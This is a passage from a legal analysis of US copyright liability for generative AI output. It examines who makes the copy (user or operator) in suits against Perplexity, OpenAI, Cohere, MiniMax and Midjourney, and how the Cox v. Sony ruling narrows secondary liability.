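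The comparison with Cablevision has the same weakness. A person who presses "record" is asking for a copy, because a recorder does nothing else, but a user who questions an answer engine usually wants information, so it is harder to treat her prompt as an order to copy. If a court did treat it that way, she would be the direct infringer, strictly liable unless she had a defence such as fair use. Companies may be reluctant to tell their customers this, which could be one reason most AI defendants have relied mainly on fair use.

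### The publishers' reply, and where the motions stand

The newspapers argue that Perplexity cannot blame its users because the company itself "scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" the newspapers' articles for use in its answers. They made this argument in their opposition of 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026).

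Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary publisher, Merriam-Webster, had already made a version of this argument in their own suit against Perplexity. According to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025), they argue that copying inputs and generating outputs are parts of one integrated system, and that Perplexity wants to treat them separately so that it can attribute the generation of outputs to the user.

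In 2008 the Second Circuit treated the steps of a similarly linked system separately, attributing the buffers to Cablevision and the recordings to its customers. Perplexity's system must obtain an article before it can quote it, but under that approach this does not necessarily make Perplexity the one who copies the article into an answer. The publishers' better argument is probably about selection. Cablevision never picked a programme, whereas Perplexity's software selects which articles to retrieve for a question, and the model determines which of their words appear in the answer. Garhart emphasises this difference. He expects Perplexity to reply that it built a general-purpose tool, makes no editorial judgment when a query arrives and never meant to reproduce anything word for word. He answers that the volition rule has never required an intent to infringe, only that the defendant's own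 conduct caused the copying.

Garhart also asks which act is the alleged infringement. It could be crawling the article, storing it in an index, loading it into working memory when a query runs, or generating text that closely follows it. The user plays no part in crawling and indexing that happen before the prompt, and she triggers the loading without knowing it. Only the generated text gives her what she asked for, and generating it is the only act for which Perplexity can plausibly call her the copier.

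No court appears to have ruled on any of Perplexity's motions on this point by early December 2026. The oldest motion is in the Britannica case, which Law360's *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) lists as before Judge Jennifer Rochon. Perplexity filed it in November 2025, arguing that the claim over its outputs relied on users' "atypical usage", as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reported. Britannica opposed the motion three weeks later. The motion in the newspapers' case has been pending since the spring.

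The newest motion, from August 2026, is in CNN's suit over its stories, videos and images. Perplexity again says it is not liable for automated responses to prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. When CNN sued, a company spokesman gave a different defence, "You can't copyright facts", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*. That defence doesn't depend on who made the copy, because nobody infringes if an answer takes only facts from an article.

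Other courts have let cases over AI outputs continue without deciding who made the copies:

- In *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, the judge refused in August 2025 to dismiss or transfer the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the dispute was over whether the New York court was the right one to hear it.
- In the Ziff Davis case, OpenAI challenged six of the nine claims before Stein, but not the claim that ChatGPT's outputs directly infringe.
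- In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, a direct claim over AI-written summaries of news articles survived a motion to dismiss, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025).

The New York Times's older suit against OpenAI has not settled the issue either. Perplexity points out that nobody raised the volition argument before Stein, who is also hearing that case. In November 2026, the publishers suing OpenAI, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a fair use ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

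Garhart thinks Perplexity will probably not win the volition argument on a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge must accept the facts in the complaint and, as Stein noted in the Ziff Davis case, may not choose between two plausible inferences from them. Deciding whether Perplexity's design or the user's prompt caused a copy may well require such a choice. The motion could still help the company if it reduces the number of works in dispute or forces the newspapers to say more precisely what Perplexity did.

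### Reddit v. SerpApi: who ran the queries

In the summer of 2026 a Manhattan federal judge held that Perplexity could plausibly be a direct wrongdoer, but the wrong was not copying. Google's SearchGuard system uses CAPTCHAs and similar tests to keep automated visitors away from its search results. SerpApi sells a tool that allegedly gets past these tests by imitating a human visitor. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used the tool to collect snippets of Reddit posts from Google's results and fed them into the database behind its answers.

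Reddit sued both companies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to protected works. The judge let most of the suit proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had circumvented SearchGuard directly, because the company set the parameters and conducted "the actual queries itself".

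A person can break this rule without copying anything. SearchGuard controls who can reach the material, but not what they do with it afterwards. The judge compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. Reddit had also sued SerpApi under a separate provision on tools that defeat protections against copying, and the judge dismissed that claim.

The statute also made attribution easier than it is in the newspapers' case, because one provision covers those who make or sell circumvention tools and another covers those who use them. The judge could therefore apply the first to SerpApi and the second to Perplexity. The Copyright Act does not make this distinction for copying.

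Perplexity could find some support in the ruling. It was SerpApi's customer, and the judge treated the customer who ran the tool as the direct actor, which is roughly how Perplexity wants Preska to treat its own users. The newspapers can answer that a user who types a question isn't running anything against their websites, because Perplexity's software decides what to search for and fetches the results. That is a sensible argument about who did the fetching, but it doesn't settle who made the copy in the answer.

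### Photocopiers, recorders and commissioned artists

Since *Netcom*, judges have compared new systems to familiar machines, and both sides in these disputes will keep doing so. An image generator is a useful test of such comparisons because it often has no document to retrieve. Suppose a user asks for a picture of an archaeologist with a hat and a whip, and the system draws Indiana Jones. The user did not name the character, and the system added protected details that the prompt did not mention. The same prompt might have produced an unknown character instead.

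| Who or what does the work | Who picks the protected work | Can it add protected detail that nobody requested? | Does the same request give the same result? | Who makes the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Customer | No | Yes | Customer |
| Copy shop with a clerk | Customer | No | Yes | Shop |
| Cablevision's recorder | Customer, from the channels on offer | No | Yes, for a given broadcast | Customer |
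| Commissioned artist | Client or artist | Yes | No | Artist, and perhaps the client |
| Answer engine asked for a named article | User | Sometimes | Not always | Undecided |
| Image generator given a general description | Nobody, or the system | Yes | No | Undecided |

A user who asks for the contents of a named article is comparable to a customer who records a film, because both pick a work and want a copy of it. The Cablevision customer was responsible for the copy because she chose the programme. The comparison lacks that basis in the archaeologist example, where the user has not chosen a work.

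People often copy things they have not seen. Someone who records a live broadcast may capture a protected song when she expected only an interview. She still chose the broadcast that included the song, whereas a user who asks for an archaeologist and gets Indiana Jones has not chosen a film that includes him.

A photocopier and a copy-shop clerk both reproduce only what they are given, though the clerk is a human employee, which helps copyright owners. An artist adds details the client did not supply. If a client asks a painter for an archaeologist and the painter delivers Indiana Jones, the natural conclusion is that the painter copied the character. If the client had asked for Indiana Jones by name, the painter would still have copied him, and the client might be liable as well. The painter comparison fits image generators, which fill in a short description from patterns in their training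 data.

Generative AI also differs from a copying machine because its results vary. According to an article in the National Law Review, using it is hardly as simple as pressing "copy", because the outputs are novel and hard to predict. If two people type the same words and only one receives a protected character, the prompt cannot explain the difference. Nobody at the company chose which of them would receive the character, but the company did choose the training data, the amount of randomness and whether to check the output before showing it.

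However, randomness does not always help the user's case. Perplexity suspects that the newspapers needed many attempts to get their examples. A person who asks forty times until the full article appears clearly intends to get it, like someone who keeps feeding the same page into a photocopier that jams.

Even when a user makes a precise request, the operator's choices may decide whether the output is a copy. According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers suing Cohere say that its software can reproduce a news article when retrieval is on, but that the same request often produces an invented article under the publisher's name when retrieval is off.

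The blog internetcases draws a related distinction from the older cases. Netcom's copies were a side effect of running a newsgroup server, while Aereo designed its system to retransmit broadcasts. A system built to produce the infringing result can make its operator responsible even if a customer triggers it. Perplexity's answer engine falls somewhere between the two. The company built it to answer questions from other people's writing, so some copying is likely, but copying is not its purpose.

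The commissioned artist is probably the best analogy for a short, general prompt, but it does not settle whom a copyright owner can sue. Unlike a painter, an image generator is not a person and cannot be sued, so someone still has to explain why its output is the company's act.

### The library as the act of copying

Pager argues in *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?* that the company acted earlier, when it assembled a collection of works and made that collection available for users to copy from. The system has already taken in these works and draws its copy from them. Pager considers the company's earlier conduct the volitional act that justifies direct liability. He refers to the "system" as liable, which has to mean the company behind it.

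A copyright owner would have to prove that the work was in the training data and that the output is substantially similar to the protected parts of the work. The first proof is needed because independently writing the same sentence as someone else is not copying. If the company will not say whether it trained on the work, a court could infer this from the developer's access to the work and from similarities that are unlikely to be a coincidence. Proving both would establish infringement unless the company had a defence, such as fair use.

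Under Pager's approach, a user who writes a prompt to get the expression of a specific work, and gets it, is also a direct infringer. Intent matters here, even though infringement is a strict liability wrong, because it connects the user to a particular work, just as choosing a programme connected Cablevision's customer to it. Someone who asks for "the first five paragraphs" of an article would therefore be liable along with the company, but the company alone would be liable when someone asks for an archaeologist.

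This result is attractive because it reflects what each party contributed and does not force a court to pick one culprit. It also addresses Perplexity's complaint about atypical prompts. Pager says that recent studies have found infringing outputs with "nontrivial frequency", although people first dismissed them as improbable or as the product of deliberately adversarial prompts.

*Cartoon Network* is the obvious obstacle, because Cablevision also assembled a collection and let customers copy from it, and the court thought this too remote from the copying. Pager's developer is closer in one respect, because it gathers the works in advance, as a video-on-demand company does, whereas Cablevision passed on whatever the networks broadcast. But a developer that gathers much of the public web has hardly selected a particular newspaper feature, and will say that its collection is as indiscriminate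 as Netcom's traffic. Netcom, however, only received what its users and other servers sent, while a developer goes out and collects the works itself.

Retrieval raises a different problem, because an article published this morning is not in the training data of any model released last month. If Perplexity had already copied the article into its index, the index can serve as the library, and Pager's reasoning applies easily. If the software fetched the page only after the user asked the question, the company had no stored copy to make available, and the newspapers would have to base their claim on the fetching.

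Pager's approach also leaves open who is liable when more than one company is involved. When an operator rents a model from a developer, the developer assembled the training library and the operator offered it to the public. Pager's volitional act includes both steps, so perhaps both companies are liable, but a court looking for a single act by a single defendant would have trouble finding one.

### Leaving the question to a jury

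Goranin proposes a jury instruction for generative AI cases. He treats volition as a form of proximate causation and starts from the examples of the copy shop and the photocopier. The jury would decide whether the company's conduct was close enough to the copying to make the company a direct infringer. Goranin does not think this question should settle a case alone, and fair use and secondary liability would still be considered separately.

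A jury could consider all the facts that the button test leaves out. It could treat a request for a named article differently from a question about Vermeer, even though the same system answered both.

Goranin also considers how a developer's precautions might affect the analysis. Care is no defence to a strict liability wrong, but precautions can bear on causation. Suppose a company blocks long quotations from newspapers, and a user gets around the block by asking for one sentence at a time and joining the results. Her persistence is a good reason to say that she made the copy. If the company had no block and the article appeared in reply to an ordinary question, it would be much harder to say that she had intervened.

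A similar conclusion follows from Copyhype, which argues that copyright owners should be able to sue the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For unrequested copying, that is nearly always the company. It can compare an answer with the articles it retrieved before showing it to the user, who often doesn't know that the text is someone else's.

The jury could end up deciding instead whether the company was careful, which is a negligence question. Judge Walker's warning in *Polyvore* about the "confusing baggage" of proximate cause seems apt. The judge would need to instruct jurors that precautions matter only as evidence of whose conduct produced the copy, and jurors might still confuse the two questions.

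### A machine that supplies the volition

Courts have generally assumed that an automatic system cannot act volitionally. Chatterjee and Fromer (2019) challenge that assumption in *Minds, Machines, and the Law*. They wrote before ChatGPT existed but already considered bots that fetch songs on request and software that makes new pictures after training on old ones.

They begin with an odd consequence of *Cartoon Network*. The court assumed that a human employee who makes a copy acts volitionally. If a person replaced each server on the internet, with instructions to copy every incoming message and pass it on, every relay point would therefore have volition, even though the servers that do the same job now have none.

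Chatterjee and Fromer borrow a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers between how a mental state feels and what it does. Pain feels unpleasant, but it also has a function, since damage to the body causes it and it makes a person recoil. Most philosophers accept that a machine could in principle have the function without the feeling, including John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that a computer program could have a mind. In his "Chinese Room" argument, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages. Searle denies that the man understands the messages, but grants that his replies could pass for a native speaker's.

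Chatterjee and Fromer think copyright liability probably depends on function rather than conscious experience. American copyright law mainly aims to preserve authors' incentives, and a copy threatens those incentives whether or not anyone consciously experienced making it. The law already holds people liable for copying they were unaware of. A court found the singer Michael Bolton liable for subconsciously copying an Isley Brothers song decades after its release. If he did not need to know that he was copying, it is hard to see why a machine would need to be conscious.

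They suggest that the relevant function is the ability to consider what one has been asked to copy and to decline. A basic photocopier cannot do this, because it copies whatever is on the glass. A more capable computer could, and its provider, not the machine itself, would then be directly liable for the copies it made, much as an employer is for an employee's. This fills a gap in the commissioned artist analogy by treating the system as the artist and the company as the artist's employer. However, it requires treating software as a kind of legal agent, which the law of agency does not currently accept.

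Many current chatbots seem to meet this standard, since they can recognise and refuse a request for the full text of a song or an article. Chatterjee and Fromer also mention a stricter possible standard, that the machine must be able to judge whether a copy would be fair use. The legal scholar Dan Burk doubts that algorithms can do this properly, because fair use depends so much on context. In 2019 Chatterjee and Fromer thought such a machine was far off. Language models can now write a competent fair use analysis, but judges disagree about fair use often enough that the standard would be hard to apply to anyone.

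As its authors recognise, the theory may lead companies to prefer machines that cannot refuse, since the ability to refuse would make the companies liable. In *CoStar*, by contrast, LoopNet's power to reject photographs did not make it a direct infringer. Under the theory, an access provider that installed a piracy filter might also turn its network into a volitional copier, which is close to the result Judge Whyte was trying to avoid in *Netcom*.

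A court could reduce this problem by asking whether the company could reasonably have built a system that checks before it copies, rather than whether it did build one. But the court would then be judging mostly the company's design, and the machine's volition would matter little. Chatterjee and Fromer consider having the machine flag doubtful material for a human, such as a lawyer, to approve before the machine copies it. This would involve a person at the moment of copying, but an answer engine's users would have to wait for the review.

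## When a company is liable for its users' copying

If Perplexity is right that the user makes the copy, the user is the direct infringer and the copyright owner can sue her. Owners would usually rather sue the company, because users are numerous, hard to identify and rarely able to pay much. They argue that the company is secondarily liable for what its users did.

For decades a copyright owner could often hold a company liable for its users' copying by proving that the company knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). The newspapers suing Perplexity therefore depend more on their direct infringement claim than they did when they filed it in December 2025.

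### The Betamax and file sharing

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Judges took the idea from tort law. In 1911 the Supreme Court held a film producer liable for advertising its films for showings that infringed an author's copyright. In 1971 the Second Circuit stated a broader test that covered a person who knew about the infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

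In 1984 the Supreme Court decided whether Sony was liable for copies that customers made with its Betamax home video recorder. Film studios had sued Sony and several retailers because customers were recording television programmes. A lower court held Sony liable, partly because infringement was a major use of the machine. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that recording a programme to watch later at home was not infringement, so the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony could not be held liable merely because it should have known that some buyers would also make unlawful copies.

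The Betamax case could also help an AI company because secondary liability requires a direct infringement by somebody, and a user with a good defence has not infringed. Someone who asks a chatbot for an article only to read it at home may compare herself to the Betamax owner. The comparison is imperfect, because the Betamax owner was recording programmes that broadcasters had already sent to her television, while the chatbot's user may be avoiding a newspaper's subscription fee. But if her fair use defence succeeds, the company is not secondarily liable for her copy, even if it encouraged her to make it.

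In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company that sets out to encourage infringement cannot escape liability by pointing to the lawful uses of its product. The case concerned two distributors of file-sharing software, and the Ninth Circuit had thought the Betamax ruling protected them because the software had lawful uses. The companies had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, had declined to install filters, and made more money the more heavily people used the software. The Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself to make a company liable.

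### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to detect illegal downloads and trace them to particular internet connections. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice and suspended the service if more arrived. After thirteen notices, Cox could end the subscription. During that time, it ended 32 subscriptions for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the identified infringement.

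The music companies argued that Cox was contributorily liable for its users' copying because it kept serving connections it knew had been used to infringe, and that it was also vicariously liable. They did not claim that Cox had copied anything itself. A jury agreed on both points and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim but upheld the contributory one, reasoning that a company is contributorily liable if it supplies a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe.

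Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, rejected that rule. A company that provides a service is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service to infringe, and a copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways. The owner can show that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as the file-sharing companies had, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged piracy, though weakly, and internet access has lawful uses.

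The music companies objected that this would make one of the safe harbours in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 pointless. Congress had protected access providers that cut off repeat infringers, which suggests it thought providers that did not could be liable. Thomas replied that the Act created new defences but no new liability.

His opinion treats the results of the Betamax case and *Grokster* as the whole law of contributory infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes the majority as "seemingly" rejecting the test of knowledge plus material contribution. The Bloomberg Government commentary *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* supports the result but calls it striking that the Court did not engage with decades of lower-court decisions.

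Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that the list of routes to liability was closed. *Grokster* had expressly left room for other rules from judge-made law, and she would have applied the rule on aiding and abetting. Under that rule, the defendant must intend to help the wrong succeed, although a court can sometimes infer that intent from what the defendant knew. Her example is a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox lacked that certainty because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the password.

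Sotomayor thought the majority's rule gave access providers far too much protection. Under it, Cox could sign up a customer without risking liability even if he told Cox that another provider had cut him off after years of piracy.

Her approach would be harder on AI companies than it was on Cox. A chatbot's operator usually has the user's account, the exact request and the answer, which its own computers produced, so it could find out who copied what. Cox could not. Under the majority's rule, knowing this is not enough to make the operator liable.

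### Claims that owners gave up

Before *Cox*, claims based on users' copying were surviving early challenges. In April 2025 the New York court handling the OpenAI cases allowed contributory claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to proceed, as Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports. In December 2025 Judge Stein allowed a similar claim by Ziff Davis. He applied a standard of "actual or constructive knowledge", which is met if OpenAI knew or should have known about infringement by ChatGPT's users. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World warned at the time, in *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox* might make that standard wrong.

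After the ruling, OpenAI asked for judgment on these claims, and in June 2026 the Times dropped its claim against OpenAI. The Times then tried a new claim against Microsoft, alleging that it had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and "designed it specifically to train OpenAI's models" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). This theory treated OpenAI, which had copied articles for training, as the direct infringer instead of ChatGPT's users.

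Stein refused in August to let the Times and the Daily News add this theory, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints so late. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), he also dismissed their "material contribution" claims based on users' infringement, and they cannot bring those claims again. McKool Smith reports that the music publishers suing Anthropic, led by Concord, gave up their contributory and vicarious claims.

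The owners gave up before a judge had to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot, so these events mainly show how experienced lawyers read the case.

*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is the earlier AI ruling that *Cox* puts most at risk. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon allowed news publishers to pursue Cohere both for its own copying and for its users' infringement. At the time, knowledge could still support a contributory claim in her New York court, where Stein also sits. Any secondary claim based on what Cohere knew is now unlikely to survive. The publishers would have to prove that Cohere encouraged its customers to infringe, or meet the separate test for vicarious liability. The direct claim over Cohere's summaries is safer, because *Cox* concerned only secondary liability.

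### Advertising with someone else's characters

Copyright owners can still prove inducement with several kinds of evidence. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) mentions product design, marketing and internal communications. Marketing was decisive in the first Hollywood case to test this.

MiniMax, a Chinese company, runs Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos from written prompts. It calls the service a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax in September 2025, alleging that it had advertised Hailuo with AI-generated pictures and videos of their superheroes and had paid Instagram users to do the same.

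Nanonoble, a Singapore company that the studios sued as part of MiniMax's business, argued that it was neither a direct nor a contributory infringer. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), the company pointed out that the studios had generated 52 of the allegedly infringing videos themselves, and that a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright.

In May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* reports that he treated the lawyers' samples as plausible evidence that Hailuo readily produces infringing images when prompted. Judge Stein had drawn a similar inference from Ziff Davis's own prompts to ChatGPT. Blumenfeld also held that the advertising was enough to plead inducement. He found it plausible that MiniMax had committed "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary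 infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

Because the studios could plead both claims in the alternative, the judge did not need to decide whether MiniMax or its users made any particular picture. MiniMax has since filed a counterclaim which, according to McKool Smith, argues that the studios accepted Hailuo's terms of use when they tested the service, and that those terms require users to cover MiniMax's losses. If courts accepted that argument, a copyright owner could hardly investigate an AI service without agreeing to cover the company's losses from a later lawsuit.

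The image generator Midjourney faces a similar suit from the same studios. In July 2026 it asked Judge John Kronstadt to end the contributory claim. It argues that there is no evidence it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios answered in August that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. They allege that Midjourney publicly uses many of the infringing pictures to attract customers and sell them more expensive subscriptions, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*.

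In its reply, Midjourney said the studios were relying partly on "third-party conduct not attributable to Midjourney", in the words of MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Attribution therefore matters even to the contributory claim. If a user's picture of a Disney character appears on a page that Midjourney runs, the court may have to decide whether Midjourney is promoting infringement or a customer is showing off her work. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), and Kronstadt does not appear to have ruled by early December.

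Under the inducement rule, two companies could run the same model and produce the same pictures, yet only the one that advertised with superheroes would be contributorily liable, because liability depends on intent. A company can therefore remove much of the risk through careful marketing, without changing what the model produces.

### Part of a product

A chatbot has lawful uses, such as drafting letters and fixing computer programs, so a copyright owner will struggle to prove that the operator tailored the whole service to infringement. *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided on 5 May 2026, suggests that an owner may do better by suing over one component.

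NVIDIA offers the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models. Authors alleged that it included scripts (small programs) for downloading a dataset called The Pile and preparing it for training, and that The Pile contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA argued that its toolkit was as general-purpose as Cox's internet service. But the authors had sued over the scripts, and the judge found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use. Copyhype noted a view that the scripts also met the inducement test. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) cautions that the judge had to accept the authors' allegations as true, so NVIDIA may still disprove them.

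Liability depends largely on how finely a court may divide a product. If a copyright owner could isolate a chatbot's answers to one kind of request, almost any general-purpose system would contain a part that does nothing but infringe. A reasonable limit would be to judge a component on its own only if the company built it separately, as NVIDIA allegedly did with its scripts. A chatbot's ability to recite an article would not qualify, because the same weights also produce its recipes and business letters. A feature built to fetch articles from behind newspaper paywalls would be closer to the scripts.

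### Ignored complaints

Courts have been less consistent about companies that receive specific complaints and do nothing. A photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices he sent about his pictures. Six days after *Cox*, a California judge let all his copyright claims continue, reasoning that Cox, unlike Twitter, had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit conclude that *Cox* does not protect deliberate blindness to specific infringements, at least at this early stage.

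In a case against eBay, by contrast, the court held that knowingly leaving listings up was not inducement. A man who owned music copyrights had complained about listings for karaoke machines that allegedly contained his songs. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that eBay apparently acted on his notices but would not keep similar listings off the site.

The eBay ruling is easier to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, under which a company is not contributorily liable merely because it knew of infringement and did too little to prevent it. The Twitter ruling is closer to Sotomayor's approach, because the photographer had identified particular works. Disney also wrote to MiniMax, which allegedly carried on as before. After *Cox*, that letter probably helps the studios less than MiniMax's own advertisements.

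### Vicarious liability

The Supreme Court declined to review the vicarious claim in *Cox*, so it left vicarious liability unchanged. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer.

Most AI operators would struggle to deny that they can supervise their users. Cox could not see which member of a household was downloading music, and its main sanction was to disconnect the whole household. A chatbot's operator can block a single answer and leave the rest of the service running.

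Direct profit is harder to prove. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim against Cox because the company did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. Subscribers paid the same for internet access whether or not they infringed, as Netcom's customers had thirty years earlier. A chatbot subscriber likewise pays the same monthly fee whether she asks for a newspaper article or a recipe.

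A copyright owner could try to show that the protected material attracts customers. The studios have better evidence than most owners, since some people presumably joined Hailuo to make the superhero videos its advertisements featured. A newspaper might argue that people pay for an answer engine instead of buying the paper. The operator would reply that they are paying for facts, which copyright does not protect.

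In a recent case outside AI, the publishers of 243 songs, many of them recorded by Eminem, alleged that Meta had stored copies in the music libraries of its social media platforms. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the court dismissed the claims for inducement, contributory infringement and vicarious infringement. It allowed the direct infringement claim to proceed because the publishers had plausibly alleged that Meta made copies itself.

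### When every claim against the operator fails

Suppose a subscriber asks a chatbot for the first five paragraphs of a named newspaper article and gets them. The chatbot has many lawful uses, its operator has never promoted it as a way to read newspapers, and the subscriber pays a flat fee. A court that follows the button test would hold that the subscriber made the copy. The newspaper would then have these claims against the operator over the five paragraphs.

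| Claim | What the newspaper must prove about the operator | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | It made the copy | Fails, because the user made it |
| Contributory, by inducement | It actively encouraged infringement | Fails |
| Contributory, by a tailored service | Its service has no substantial lawful use | Fails |
| Vicarious | It profited directly and could supervise the user | Doubtful, because of the flat fee |

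The operator might escape liability even if it knew that its chatbot gave users the same newspaper's articles every day. The newspaper could still sue the subscriber, or sue the operator over earlier copies, such as those in a search index or a training dataset. But the operator may have a fair use defence for those copies, and if another firm trained the model, that firm made the training copies.

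Nanonoble sought roughly this result in its motion, denying direct infringement and relying on *Cox* to defeat the secondary claims. The motion failed because of the facts the studios alleged, especially about the advertising, so a company that advertised more cautiously might do better.

The result is stranger when the user did not ask for the work. According to Sterne Kessler, the studios allege that a Midjourney subscriber can type a minimal prompt that identifies no character and still get an image of a protected character. They also allege that Hailuo's pictures often contain costumes, accessories and background details "beyond what was specified in the prompt". The person who asks for an archaeologist and gets Indiana Jones is another example.

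Read literally, the button test makes her the direct infringer. Her innocence might reduce the damages but would not excuse her. Yet if Netcom escaped liability because it had no link to Hubbard's works in particular, she should too, since she has no link to the film. If a court also accepted the company's argument that its system merely responds automatically, it would have to conclude that nobody made the copy.

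Secondary liability would then disappear too, because there would be no direct infringement for the company to induce. Even a company that had advertised its generator with pictures of Indiana Jones could avoid liability for this picture. The advertisements would be strong evidence that the company intended to induce infringement, but legally no infringement would have occurred.

If a user asks an image generator for an archaeologist and gets a film's hero, a court could treat the result as an accident that copyright law does not cover. The law does excuse an artist who independently invents a similar character, but that reasoning fails if the model produced the hero because the film was in its training data. The simpler conclusion is that the company made the copy, as the jury found when MP3tunes' software fetched album covers that no user had requested. Perplexity, in its own account of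 the cases, also accepts that a company infringes directly if its service copies without a request. The image generator's operator would probably reply that the user did request a picture. It would then have to explain why asking for an archaeologist counts as requesting that film's hero, when uploading a song did not count as requesting the album cover.

### Whether direct liability should widen

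Copyhype's proposal to replace the button test with proximate cause depends on the history of the volition rule. Judge Walker in the Cablevision case and Justice Scalia in *Aereo* defended the rule on the assumption that copyright owners could still sue for secondary liability. In 2008, a company that kept helping its users copy after learning about a specific infringement ran a serious risk of contributory liability. After *Cox*, that risk is often no longer serious, so a rule that judges defended as a way of separating direct claims from secondary ones may now leave an owner with no claim against the company.

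AI companies can reply that *Cox* deliberately protects general-purpose services. Thomas wrote that the Court was "loath to expand" secondary liability beyond its precedents. He also acknowledged that suing individual infringers "does little to stem the tide", so the justices knew they were leaving copyright owners with a weak remedy. If lower courts responded by treating the same companies as direct infringers, the companies could be worse off than before. Direct liability requires no knowledge, so an access provider that avoided liability after 163,148 notices could be strictly liable without receiving any.

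That is a good objection to making every company that builds a copying system a direct infringer, but it is less persuasive against a narrower change. The Court was cautious partly because Congress had not expressly created secondary liability for copyright infringement. Congress did expressly make "anyone" who violates the owner's exclusive rights an infringer, so that reason does not apply to a direct claim. The Court also had no reason to consider a direct claim, since the music companies never made one.

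Cox carried files that its subscribers got from other people and could not control what they did with the connection, whereas a generative system supplies the protected text or picture itself, and its operator can check the result before the user sees it. A system's lawful uses are also no defense to a claim of direct infringement. A copy shop that photocopies a textbook for a customer has made that copy, even if the rest of its work is lawful.

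A court could therefore follow *Cox* and still hold an operator directly liable when its system chose the protected work or added protected details that nobody had requested. The user would remain the copier when she named the work and asked for its text. This rule would cover the unrequested Indiana Jones but not the five paragraphs, for which the newspaper would still have to prove that the operator encouraged the copying or profited directly from it. Pager's approach would give the newspaper a claim against the operator, because it treats both the operator and the user as direct infringers in that situation. A court in New York would first have to explain why the same reasoning did not make Cablevision liable.

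## Rulings that treat AI output as the company's own

The Second Circuit decided the Cablevision case by asking who had ordered the copy. Judges in Munich have instead asked who determined the output's content. On that basis they held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced, and Google for false claims in its AI-written search summaries, although a user typed the request each time. An English judge reasoned similarly about watermarks, and a Canadian tribunal about airline fares. OpenAI won the best-known American case about a chatbot's false statement, but the court did not decide whose statement it was.

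### GEMA v. OpenAI

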